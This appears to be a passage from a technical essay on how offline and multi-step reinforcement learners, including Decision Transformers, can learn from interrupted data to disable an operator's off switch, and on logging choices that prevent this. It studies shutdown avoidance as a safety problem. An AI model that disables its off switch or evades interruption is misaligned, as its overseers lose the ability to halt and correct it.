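Here a₁ is the action executed in s₁, and π(s₁) is the action the learned policy would have chosen. With n = 1, the sum has no terms, so the shortfall is zero. In the corridor with n = 2, the sum has one term, which is 10 − 0 = 10 if the operator halts the agent and 10 − 10 = 0 otherwise. The average is 5, which equals the difference between the correct value of "go" and the value the two-step learner finds.

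A longer approach to the corridor would not reliably help. Suppose the agent starts d steps from the place where the operator can halt it and has no decisions to make on the way. A two-step learner bases each estimate on the one two steps later. If d is even, this chain of estimates lands on the place of interruption, where the maximum removes the operator's influence, and "go" is worth 10. If d is odd, the chain skips that place and counts the recorded outcome, and "go" is worth 5. Whether the agent disables the switch would depend on whether d is odd or even. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remark that for n-step methods with n greater than 1, it is not clear which policy the estimated values belong to.

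*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes n-step Q-learning with n above 1 as in principle an on-policy method, which becomes biased when it trains on stored data. Researchers use it anyway because it learns faster. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) explains that a one-step update carries information about a reward back by only one step, which is slow when rewards are far away. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) lists Rainbow and R2D2 among the agents that use uncorrected multi-step returns, accepting a less accurate final answer in exchange for less noisy updates. The 2017 off-switch result for Rainbow therefore holds only for the one-step version that Leike and colleagues chose, not for Rainbow's original multi-step design.

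How much the bias harms performance depends on how far the recorded actions differ from those the learned policy would take. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton trained agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill and found that increasing n, the number of recorded rewards used in each update, improved every algorithm they tried. Their agents were learning the value of nearly the same policy that had produced the data. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms and hands on data that differed much more from the learned policy, and performance fell as n grew. An operator who frequently overrides an agent also creates a large difference between the recorded actions and the learned policy. Standard benchmarks have no operator, so an agent can score well on them and still respond to interruptions.

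Interruptions don't bias values learned from recorded rewards if the learner corrects for the operator's actions. The method in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) adds to each later reward the estimated value of what the learned policy would have done, minus the estimated value of what the agent executed. Once the estimates for the corridor are right, a halted episode contributes 0 + (10 − 0) = 10 to the value of "go", and an uninterrupted one contributes 10 + (10 − 10) = 10.

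Another method estimates the value of several consecutive actions at once. According to *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this removes the bias because rewards are always credited to the actions that produced them. In the corridor, "go" followed by "forward" is worth 10, "go" followed by "halt" is worth 0, and the sequence that disables the switch is worth 9. The learner chooses the first sequence and leaves the switch alone, as long as the record contains the actions that were executed.

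*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) guarantees near-optimal results for this method only under a condition on the data called open-loop consistency, which interruptions can violate. If an operator steps in only on bad branches, a sequence that ends in "forward" looks better than it is, as it does when someone deletes the interrupted episodes.

### Cautious learners and rare actions

One-step Q-learning can also respond to interruptions if it is designed to be pessimistic. An offline learner trains on a fixed record and cannot try an action to check its value. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that extrapolation errors on actions outside the data bias the learner's target. Taking a maximum makes this worse because it tends to select overrated actions. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimates of rare actions or exclude those actions from the maximum. But an operator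 who often overrides the agent makes the agent's own action rare in the states where interruptions happen. The calculations below are derivations for the corridor example, not experimental results.

Suppose a record contains 1,000 episodes, and the agent leaves the switch alone in 900 and disables it in 100. The learner subtracts 10/√N from the value of each action, where N is how often the record contains that action in that state. With θ = 0.5, the agent gets through the corridor with a working switch 450 times. The learner values "go" at about 9.2 and "disable, then go" at 7, so it leaves the switch alone. With θ = 0.99, the agent gets through only 9 times. This raises the penalty on "forward" and lowers the value of "go" to about 6.3, so the learner disables the switch. With ten times as many episodes, the penalties shrink and the learner prefers "go" again.

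More data does not help if the learner excludes actions based on their share of the recorded actions. Suppose it ignores any action that makes up less than 5% of the executed actions in a state. With θ = 0.96, "forward" makes up 4% of the actions in the corridor with a working switch. Only "halt" remains there, so "go" is worth 0. The agent disabled the switch in 10% of episodes, so disabling it stays available and is worth 9.

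A milder form of caution replaces the maximum with an expectile, as *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also describes. The learner fits a single number to the values of the recorded actions, giving weight τ to values above that number and 1 − τ to values below it. With τ = 0.5 the result is the average, as in Sarsa, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum, as in Q-learning. In the corridor with θ = 0.5, the expectile is 10τ, so a learner with τ = 0.7 values "go" at 7 and disables the switch. A higher τ helps by raising this value, but more frequent interruptions lower it again. With τ = 0.9 and θ = 0.9, "go" is worth only 5.

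To find out whether a learner is indifferent to interruption, we can look at how it updates a step that came before one. The update's target may contain what happened after the interruption, either as recorded rewards or as the value of the operator's action. If it does, and nothing corrects for the operator's choice, interruptions change what the agent learns about its own earlier choices. For a pessimistic learner, we also have to check how it treats actions that interruptions have made rare. A return-conditioned model labels each step with the recorded return-to-go and never estimates the value of the next state.

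## What a return-conditioned model learns from interrupted data

Interruptions affect a return-conditioned model differently from Sarsa. Sarsa averages the interrupted and uninterrupted outcomes of an action, while a return-conditioned model learns what the recorded agent did when a given return followed. If only uninterrupted episodes reached the return that the user asks for, the interrupted ones don't affect the model's actions, and in a deterministic task it can learn the same policy as Q-learning. Other target returns lead it to disable the off switch, or to halt when no operator is present.

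### The Decision Transformer step by step

The best-known return-conditioned model is the Decision Transformer. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT and other language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Chen and colleagues write each recorded episode as the sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T is the return-to-go. R_t stands before a_t although it depends on what happened after a_t. This is possible because every episode in the record is already over.

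The network receives the last K steps, which makes 3K items. In three of the four Atari games that Chen and colleagues tried, K was 30. A mask hides everything after s_t, so the network has to predict a_t from R_t, s_t and the earlier steps. If the agent chooses among a few separate actions, the loss is the average over all steps of

−log p(a_t | R_t, s_t, earlier steps)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.

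This loss gives a step from a failed episode the same weight as a step from a successful one. Steps from failed episodes train the network to predict the actions that preceded failure. The target return is used only when someone runs the model. After each executed action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, so a negative reward raises it. If the target is 10 and the first reward is 3, the network predicts the next action for a target of 7.

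Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with random walks on a graph, in which every step earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal. A model trained on these walks can generate the shortest path when conditioned on the highest possible return at each node, even though the walks themselves were random. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key and carry it through a second room to a door in a third. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic variant of Q-learning, succeeded 13.1% of the time because it could not propagate the value of reaching the door back over so many steps.

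### The policy that training approaches

What would such a model learn from unlimited data, if its network could represent any policy? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, answer this with one formula. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. The model therefore learns how often the behaviour policy β executed action a in state s, counting only the cases in which the return g followed. By Bayes' rule, this frequency is

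π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P_β(g | s, a) / P_β(g | s)

Here g is the target return, and P_β(g | s, a) is the probability that this return follows when the agent executes a in s and the behaviour policy continues from there. The denominator is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The model thus starts from the behaviour policy and gives more weight to actions that often led to the target. Suppose the recorded agent chose action a 20% of the time and action b 80%, and reached the target in half of the cases after a and in one of eight after b. The weights are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for a and 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 for b, so the model chooses each action half the time, even though a was four times as likely to reach the target. The Decision Transformer fits the formula if we count the recent history as part of the state. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*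 (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for continuous returns.

Interruptions affect this formula in two places. The first is β(a | s), which is how often each action is executed in a state. If the log records executed actions, β is the interruptible policy INT(π), so the model has many examples of the operator's action to imitate in states where the operator often steps in. The second is P_β(g | s, a), because the return depends on everything that happens after a. If the operator tends to interfere ten steps after an action, that action can lose weight even in a state where the operator never interferes.

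Training a return-conditioned model on off-policy data therefore does not give it an off-policy target, because nothing in the training replaces the operator's later actions with the agent's own. In this respect the model resembles an n-step Q-learner whose target contains the whole episode. However, the n-step learner averages the returns that followed an action, while the return-conditioned model counts how many of them equal the target return, and this difference determines what happens in the corridor.

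### The corridor example for each target return

The following numbers are the formula's results for the corridor example when the log records executed actions. As before, the recorded agent chooses "go" in 90% of episodes, and the operator halts it in a share θ of those episodes.

With a target of 10, the probability of "go" is

0.9 × (1 − θ) / [0.9 × (1 − θ)] = 1

The θ cancels, so the model never disables the switch, whether the operator halted the recorded agent on half of its visits or on 99% of them. In the corridor, a return of 10 never followed "halt", so the model always picks "forward". This is the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task, which Q-learning also finds.

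With a target return of 9, the model always disables the switch, because no other choice in the training data led to a return of exactly 9. Disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1, which raises the remaining target from 9 to 10, and the model then goes forward.

A user may care only that the return is high and ask for "at least 9". Both ways of getting through the corridor now qualify, and the model chooses between them by how often each appears in the record. It disables the switch with probability

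0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − θ)]

The more reliable the off switch was during data collection (the higher θ was), the more likely the model is to disable it. The model disables the switch 18% of the time at θ = 0.5 and 92% of the time at θ = 0.99, although the recorded agent disabled it in only one episode out of ten in both cases.

Given a target return of 0, the model chooses "go" and then "halt", since every recorded return of 0 came from a halted episode. It does this even when nobody is there to halt it. If the operator had never interrupted the recorded agent, the data would contain no return of 0 and no examples of halting.

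| Target return (θ = 0.5) | Chance of disabling the switch | Action in the corridor with a working switch | Average return with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | forward | 10 |
| 9 | 100% | does not arise | 9 |
| at least 9 | 18% | forward | 9.8 |
| 0 | 0% | halt | 0 |
| none (imitates all episodes) | 10% | halt half of the time | 5.4 |

With a target of 10, the model chooses "go", which is right when an operator caused the failures. If a jammed door had caused them, the returns would be the same and the model would still choose "go", although repairing the door would be better. Q-learning gets both cases right. The return-conditioned model does not distinguish them because at the start it uses only the final return, and aiming for 10 makes it disregard both the operator and the jammed door.

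### When the model agrees with Q-learning

The agreement at a target of 10 is an instance of a more general result, which follows from two theorems of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. They consider tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and they make three assumptions. From every starting state, the target return must occur in the data with probability at least α. At every step, the reward and the next state may differ from what a fixed rule predicts with probability at most ε, so the environment is nearly deterministic. Finally, the target must fall by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. Under Theorem 1, the model's average return then falls short of the target by at most

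ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the bound is 0 and the model reaches its target. By Corollary 2, if the target from each starting state is the highest return achievable from there, the model performs as well as an optimal policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not discuss interruptions, but their theorems hold for any behaviour policy that sometimes reaches the target. If the log contains executed actions, an interruption only changes the behaviour policy. The environment still responds to "forward" and "halt" as it always did, so a deterministic task stays deterministic however unpredictably the operator acts. The optimal return in Corollary 2 also depends only on the task. It follows that a return-conditioned model learns to behave optimally in the uninterrupted task under four conditions:

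- The environment is deterministic.
- The log contains the executed actions.
- Some recorded episodes reach the uninterrupted optimum.
- The user sets the target to that optimum.

The model can choose an action at the start only if the recorded agent executed that action in some episode that reached the target. Because the environment is deterministic, the model receives the same reward and reaches the same state as the recorded agent did. From there, the recorded agent collected exactly what remains of the target. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the model has collected the target by the end of the episode. No policy can collect more in the uninterrupted task, so every action the model took was optimal.

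An interrupted episode can still contribute to this result if the operator replaced an action with an equally good one. The episode still reached the optimum, and the model may imitate the operator at that step without lowering its return.

Interruptions can also affect the choice between equally good routes. Suppose two routes both earn 10, the recorded agent used them equally often, and the operator halted it on 90% of its trips along route A but never on route B. Of all recorded episodes, 5% earned 10 on route A and 50% did so on route B. In the proof of Theorem 1, the model's episodes have the same distribution as the recorded episodes that reached the target, so a model with a target of 10 takes route A only 9% of the time. Its policy is optimal, but it mostly avoids the route where the operator intervenes. Q-learning has no such preference once its estimates have converged, because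 it values both routes at 10.

### What happens when a condition fails

In a stochastic environment, a high target return can favour an action that earned a high return only by luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with three small single-decision examples. The numbers here are for ε = 0.1.

In the simplest example, the only action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A user who conditions the model on a return of 1 gets 0.1 on average. The model makes no error, but no policy can average a return of 1.

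In another example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky one gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The recorded agent chose them equally often. With a target of 1, the model always chooses the risky action, because the safe one never gave exactly 1, and its average reward is 0.1. Setting the target to 0.9 makes it choose the safe action every time.

The last example has no such solution. The good action gives a return of 1 in 90% of cases and the bad action in 10%, and otherwise the return is 0. The recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time. With a target return of 1, the good action has weight 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad action 0.9 × 0.1, so the model chooses each half of the time. Its average return is 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. A target of 0 gives a worse result, and the data contain no other returns to use as targets.

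An operator can create this last situation. To extend the example, suppose the agent itself chooses the two actions equally often. Without an operator, a model with a target of 1 would pick the good action 90% of the time. If the operator replaces the good action with the bad one in 80% of the cases where the agent chooses it, the log contains the good action 10% of the time, as in the example, and the model picks it only half of the time. In a deterministic task, this influence disappears because a bad action never leads to the optimal return, so its weight is zero no matter how often the operator forced it.

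Later interruptions also cause trouble, because they make ordinary success rare, so a larger share of successes come from luck. We can add a third choice to the corridor example, a gamble that avoids the corridor and returns 10 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The recorded agent goes through the corridor with a working switch in 80% of episodes, disables the switch in 10% and gambles in 10%. With a target of 10 and no interruptions, the model gambles about once in 800 episodes. At θ = 0.99, it gambles in 11% of episodes, and at θ = 0.999, in 56%. Q-learning values the gamble at 0.1 in all three cases. In the bound in Theorem 1, frequent interruptions likewise make α small, which multiplies the effect of any randomness in the environment.

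*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes failures of this kind to a mismatch between what counts as success in training and what the user later measures. Paster and colleagues criticize the Decision Transformer for relying on luck. However, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that return-conditioned and related methods remain near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic.

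In practice, the damage can be slight even in a random environment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. A Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal profit, and a simpler return-conditioned network 97.0%. But a model that imitated the recorded prices without a target return earned 96.8%, because the recorded pricing was already good. When Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, both return-conditioned models fell to about 86%, while the imitation model still earned at least 95%. Conditioning on returns therefore contributed little to the good scores.

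The condition on the log is just as important. If the log records intended actions rather than executed ones, "forward" in the corridor has a return of 10 on some visits and 0 on others. The operator's interruptions then look like randomness in the environment, and the theorems no longer apply.

Choosing the right target may be the hardest condition to meet. Users rarely know the highest achievable return in advance, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the target then takes considerable effort to tune. According to Wachi and colleagues, users typically take the best return in the data. In the corridor, this works if the data contain an uninterrupted trip. With θ = 0.99, only 0.9% of episodes earn 10, so a record of 100 episodes has a 40% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the best return is 9, and the model disables the switch.

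Tuning the target by trial can be worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran each return-conditioned model with several targets and reported the best result, which is normal practice on benchmarks. Suppose a user does this in the corridor while the operator is still halting trips. At θ = 0.5, the operator halts half of the trips made with a target of 10, so that target earns 5 on average, while a target of 9 earns 9. The user will choose 9 and get a model that always disables the switch. This happens whenever θ exceeds 0.1, the same threshold as for Sarsa. The model would have been indifferent to interruption with the right target, but the search picks the target that earns the most reward with the interruptions in place.

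Wachi and colleagues propose such a search as a safety method. They train a model offline with one target for reward and another for safety costs, then adjust both targets during live operation to maximize reward while keeping costs below a limit. In the corridor, their method would protect the off switch only if the designer counted disabling it as a cost.

### Resuming after an interruption

The derivation covers episodes that run without interruption from the start, but a safely interruptible agent must also behave well when it regains control partway through. A model that subtracts rewards from a fixed target can have trouble here. Under the off-switch gridworld's scoring, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 50, so an agent d steps from the goal can collect at most 50 − d. Suppose the user sets this as the target and the operator then holds the agent in place for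 one step. Subtracting the −1 reward for that step raises the target to 51 − d, but the agent can still collect at most 50 − d.

No recorded episode can contain this combination of state and target, so the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network will still produce an action by generalizing from similar cases, but neither theorem covers what it does. Q-learning avoids this problem because it stores a best action for every state, whatever happened earlier in the episode. The user could also lower the target to 50 − d after the interruption, if they know the best return from the new state.

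The Decision Transformer has a further problem because it also takes the recent history as input. In an experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the training data contained two kinds of episode in which a point moved around a plane with a wall. In the first kind, the point moved up from the starting area and missed the goal. In the second, it started elsewhere and reached the goal. The paths overlapped, so a model could get from the starting area to the goal by following the first kind of path and then switching to the second. A simple return-conditioned network that was given the present state but no history did this almost as well as methods based on bootstrapping. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because every recorded episode with the same beginning had continued upwards. An agent that has just been halted is in a similar position if every halt in its training data was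 followed by more halting.

### How much data the model needs

Even when every condition holds, a return-conditioned model may need far more data than Q-learning. For example, suppose a robot has 100 items to pack, which arrive one per step. It earns 1 for each item it packs and misses an item whenever the operator halts it. If the operator halts it on 5% of steps, the chance of an episode without interruptions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the optimal return of 100 appears about once in 170 episodes. With 200 items, the optimal return appears about once in 28,000 episodes.

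Q-learning does not need an uninterrupted episode, because it can learn the value of packing the first item from one episode and the value of packing the second from another. In a deterministic task, if its estimates start at 0, it only needs each item to have been packed in at least one recorded episode. With only three recorded episodes, the chance of that is about 99%, while the chance that at least one of the three ran without interruption is below 2%.

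This advantage depends on the robot carrying on after each interruption. If every interruption ended the episode, the last item would appear in only about 0.6% of episodes, and Q-learning would take just as long to encounter it.

With more modest targets, the model reproduces the interruptions. The most common return in the packing data is 95. Because the task is deterministic, a model given a target of 95 collects exactly 95, so it stops for five items even when there is no operator. A user who picks the target from typical episodes would get this behavior.

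Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a deterministic environment. In their example, the better first action leads to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step, but the recorded agent takes the paying action there only 10% of the time. The worse first action leads to a state where the agent can earn at most 0.5 per step, but the recorded agent takes the paying action 50% of the time. The probability of a total of k is therefore proportional to 0.1^k after the better action and to 0.5^(2k), which equals 0.25^k, after the worse one. For totals that both actions can reach, a higher target makes the worse action more likely. Only totals above H/2, where H is the number of steps, require the better action, and in a 20-step task these occur in fewer than one episode in ten billion. An operator who halts the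 agent on 90% of its steps in the more rewarding state would produce the same probabilities.

Training on limited data adds further error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect training by a term that contains 1/α, where α is now the lowest probability, across all states, that the target return follows. At the start of the corridor example, this probability falls from 0.45 to 0.009 when θ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the same prediction error can cause up to 50 times as much loss.

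They also tested the effect of rare returns in simulation. A point had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane, and the data came from random walks that drifted towards the top right. Return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal. They did poorly when only the goal gave a reward, and they never achieved a positive return when a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal. Most walks that reached the goal had spent more time in the ring than in the area it enclosed, so positive returns were rare in the data. On standard robot benchmarks, bootstrapping methods did better on most data sets, especially in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different episodes. The Decision Transformer did better when the data consisted of 25 human demonstrations with a robot hand.

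A return-conditioned model that meets the conditions of Theorem 1 cannot do better than the best episode in its data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with episodes that earned 80, 81 and 75. The model's target can be at most 81, although an agent that started like one episode and continued like another would earn more. In the packing example, if the best recorded episode contains two interruptions, the highest target the data support is 98, and the model leaves two items unpacked.

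A simpler method, filtered behaviour cloning, has the same limits and sometimes works better. It imitates only the episodes with the highest returns and uses no target return. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two methods on nine datasets from simulated walking robots, where the agent received its total reward only at the end of each episode. Filtered cloning, trained on the top 10% of episodes by return, beat the Decision Transformer on seven of them, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. It used half as many parameters and took about a third of the training time.

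In the corridor, at least a tenth of all episodes earn 10 for θ up to about 0.89, so this filter keeps only those episodes and the imitating agent never disables the switch. At θ = 0.99, only 0.9% of episodes earn 10, and the filter also keeps episodes in which the agent disabled the switch, equal to 9.1% of the data. An agent trained on the filtered data disables the switch 91% of the time.

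## How interrupted episodes are recorded and relabeled

The corridor results so far assume that the log contains the executed actions and every episode. In practice, whoever keeps the log decides which action to record, what return to assign after a shutdown, and whether to delete or relabel interrupted episodes. These decisions can determine whether the learner disables the off switch. Some that protect Q-learning harm a model trained by supervised learning, and vice versa. Figures below without a cited source are derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

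### Executed and intended actions

If the corridor log records the agent's intended actions, the failures follow "forward", as they would if a door had jammed. Q-learning can then no longer assign them to a separate action and disregard them. It values "go" at 10(1 − θ), which is 5 when θ = 0.5, and like Sarsa it disables the switch whenever θ exceeds 0.1.

Recording the intended actions makes Q-learning depend on interruptions, but it makes plain imitation, which has no target return, independent of them. An imitator of the intended actions never halts, unlike an imitator of the executed actions. It disables the switch in 10% of episodes, as the recorded agent did, whatever θ was. Without an operator, its average return is 9.9, compared with 5.4 for the imitator of the executed actions.

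A return-conditioned model with a target of 10 acts correctly with either log, because disabling the switch never led to a return of 10. Recording intended actions even helps at a target of 0, because the failures now follow "forward", so the model goes forward instead of halting.

Logging intended actions harms a return-conditioned model when the operator rescues the agent from its mistakes. Suppose a robot grips a glass correctly half of the time, for a return of 1, and wrongly half of the time, for a return of 0. The operator corrects half of the wrong grips before the glass falls, so a log of intended actions gives those wrong grips a return of 1. With a target return of 1, the correct grip has weight 0.5 × 1 and the wrong grip 0.5 × 0.5, so the model grips wrongly one time in three. Without an operator, it drops the glass each time it does so. A model trained on executed actions would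 grip correctly every time. Q-learning would learn the correct grip from either log, since even with intended actions the correct grip has an average return of 1 and the wrong grip only 0.5.

### Returns after an early stop

If a shutdown ends the episode, someone has to decide what the missing steps were worth. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, state their choice explicitly. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, and their version predicts actions with a small ordinary network instead of a transformer. When it conditions on rewards, the label for step t is an average,

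(r_t + … + r_T) / (H − t + 1)

where T is the last step of the episode and H is the maximum length. Emmons and colleagues found it important to use the same H for all episodes, which treats every step after an early end as a step with zero reward.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 100 steps, and an operator shuts it down after 20. The label for the first step is 20/100 = 0.2, so the episode looks poor even though the robot did nothing wrong. Dividing by the 20 steps that took place would give a label of 1 and remove the shutdown's effect on the label, but this rule is also biased. If the operator shuts the robot down just before a route stops earning reward, the route gets a perfect label for its 20 good steps, because the average omits the 80 steps that would have earned nothing.

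Counting missing steps as zero can also give an interrupted episode a higher return than a completed one. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 50. An agent that takes 60 steps to reach the goal has a return of −10, while an agent that the operator stops after 5 steps has a return of −5. If a user asks for −5 because it is higher, the model heads for the place where the operator stops it. This can't happen in the off-switch gridworld, because a halted agent keeps losing points until the episode ends.

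Upside-down reinforcement learning specifies a desired horizon, in steps, along with the desired outcome. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the return over a segment, a continuous stretch of an episode. A 50-step segment can serve as an example of collecting its return in 50 steps, even if the episode went on for longer, but no segment can extend past the end of its episode. If shutdowns end episodes, every long segment comes from an agent that was not shut down during it, so a user who asks for a long horizon is also asking that the agent not be shut down during that horizon.

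The effect grows quickly with the horizon. Suppose an agent with a working switch has a 1% chance of being shut down by an operator at each step, and 10% of the recorded agents disabled the switch at the start. An agent with a working switch has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. If the user specifies only the horizon, without mentioning the switch or the return, a model that conditions on it disables the switch 23% of the time for 100 steps and 94% of the time for 500.

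This problem can be avoided in two ways. The first is to log a shutdown as a series of waiting steps, so that halted episodes are as long as the others and the horizon carries no information about the operator. The second is to word the command as an upper limit. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, note that a command can mean "in exactly h steps" or "in at most h steps". With "at most", short segments also satisfy a long horizon, so a long horizon no longer requires survival.

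### Deleting interrupted episodes or steps

Deleting every episode in which the operator stepped in, an obvious remedy, raises the share of episodes in which the agent disabled the switch, because it in effect conditions on the outcome that nobody interrupted the agent. In the corridor record, it removes the 45% of episodes that ended in "halt". The agent disabled the switch in 10 of every 100 original episodes, so the share rises from 10% to 18% (10 of the remaining 55), even before anyone sets a target return. For every θ, the new share equals the chance that a return-conditioned model with a target of "at least 9" disables the switch.

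People may filter out interrupted episodes without realizing it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* mentions robots that collect their own episodes, and a success detector that selects which ones to imitate. A detector that rejects episodes with unfinished tasks also rejects most episodes that an operator stopped.

Q-learning is less sensitive to this, because it learns from what follows an action, not from how common the action is. In the corridor, the remaining episodes still show 10 for "forward" and 9 for disabling the switch, so Q-learning chooses "go". It fails when interruptions depend on where the agent ends up by chance, as in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. Orseau and Armstrong cite that example in a footnote and warn that other changes to the training examples are also likely to introduce a bias.

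El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting interrupted experience can be sound if only the interrupted steps are removed, not whole episodes. They assume that every agent is told which steps the operator interrupted, and that interruptions do not depend on the outcome of a step.

The game in their proof shows the effect of deleting interrupted steps. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1 and plays 0 only when it explores, which is 5% of the time in this illustration. An interruption forces B to play 1. If interruptions take effect on 90% of the steps, agent A's action 0 earns a reward 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. Because A sees only its own actions, it learns a value for action 0 that is one tenth of what it should be. Deleting the interrupted steps brings the reward rate back to 5%.

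The proof for step deletion doesn't apply to return-conditioned models, even when both assumptions hold. In the corridor, deleting the "halt" steps removes the examples of halting, so the model can no longer imitate them. But the operator did not interrupt the step at the start, so "go" stays in the record with its return of 0. With a target of "at least 9", the model still disables the switch 18% of the time. The proof concerns learners whose training data for a step end with the next state, whereas a return label includes the rewards from all later steps.

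The following table compares the four ways of keeping the corridor record at θ = 0.5.

| Record | Q-learning at the start | Imitation without a target | Return-conditioned model, target "at least 9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | go | disables in 10%, halts on half of its visits | disables in 18% |
| Intended actions | disable, then go | disables in 10%, never halts | disables in 18% |
| Executed actions, halted episodes deleted | go | disables in 18%, never halts | disables in 18% |
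| Executed actions, halted steps deleted | go | disables in 10%, never halts | disables in 18% |

El Mhamdi and colleagues also suggest that a learner with a neural network could train more often on steps from agents that nobody has interrupted for a long time. Selecting steps by what happened before them is harmless for a one-step learner in the limit, because earlier events don't change where an action leads from a given state. Selecting steps by whether an interruption followed would bring back the bias that comes from deleting episodes.

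### Imitating episodes relabeled with their goals

Many tasks have a goal, such as a position that a robot arm should reach, instead of a graded reward. Most early attempts miss the goal, but hindsight relabeling makes use of them by treating each one as a successful attempt to reach the state where it ended. Goal-conditioned supervised learning then trains a model to predict the recorded action from the current state and the goal that the episode reached. Brandfonbrener and colleagues relate this to return conditioning by explaining that a goal state replaces the target return.

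Goals are sometimes preferable to rewards for practical reasons. Emmons and colleagues gave their model the goal's location in a benchmark where a four-legged robot walks through mazes, and it outperformed every bootstrapping-based method they considered. They had found that the choice between goals and rewards mattered a great deal, and that the better choice depended on the task.

In the corridor, let the goal be the far end. Relabeling turns the halted episodes into examples of getting stuck in the corridor, and the rest into examples of reaching the end. A user who asks for the far end therefore gets a model that has learned only from agents that got through. For this model, the odds of disabling the switch against leaving it alone are

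(0.1 / 0.9) × 1 / (1 − θ)

The recorded agent's odds of disabling were 0.1/0.9, so relabeling multiplies them by 1/(1 − θ). This factor is 2 at θ = 0.5, 10 at θ = 0.9 and 100 at θ = 0.99.

This formula does not include the penalty for disabling the switch. The model would press the button equally often whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000, since both kinds of episode reached the far end. Conditioning on goals therefore lacks the protection that a target return of 10 provides, which works only because disabling the switch subtracts 1 from the return and so never leads to 10.

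Adding a horizon to the command can restore it if disabling the switch takes time. Suppose pressing the button is a separate step, so the agent reaches the far end in three steps if it disables the switch and in two if it doesn't. A model given the command "the far end in two steps" never presses the button, while one given "the far end in three steps" always does, provided the recorded agent never took an extra step on the route that skips the button. The two horizons behave like the target returns of 10 and 9.

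One could instead count a halted episode as a failure at every task. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, compared relabeling every outcome as a success with treating some outcomes as failures for all tasks. Treating some as failures hurt performance when data were scarce and improved it when data were plentiful. In the corridor, this approach removes only the examples that teach the agent to get stuck. It doesn't change the examples for the far end or the factor of 1/(1 − θ).

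### Relabeled steps in an off-policy learner

Hindsight experience replay relabels episodes too, but it gives the relabeled steps to Q-learning or another off-policy learner, which estimates how well each action serves each goal. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as storing whole episodes and drawing single steps from them. With probability 1/(k + 1), where k is usually 4 or 8, it keeps the goal the agent was pursuing. Otherwise it substitutes a state the agent reached later in the same episode. It then computes the reward for the chosen goal and makes an ordinary update.

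Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that Q-learning with this relabeling is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. In a deterministic environment, the state and the executed action determine the next state. Knowing which goal the agent later reached adds no information about that state, so the update target is correct for any goal. Relabeling only changes which combinations of state, action and goal the learner updates, and how often.

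Blier and Ollivier don't discuss interruptions, but the same reasoning applies to them. If the log contains executed actions, an operator's interruptions change which steps it contains and which goals the agent reached, but not the target for a given step and goal. Interruptions therefore don't change what hindsight experience replay learns in a deterministic environment, provided the log still covers the relevant actions.

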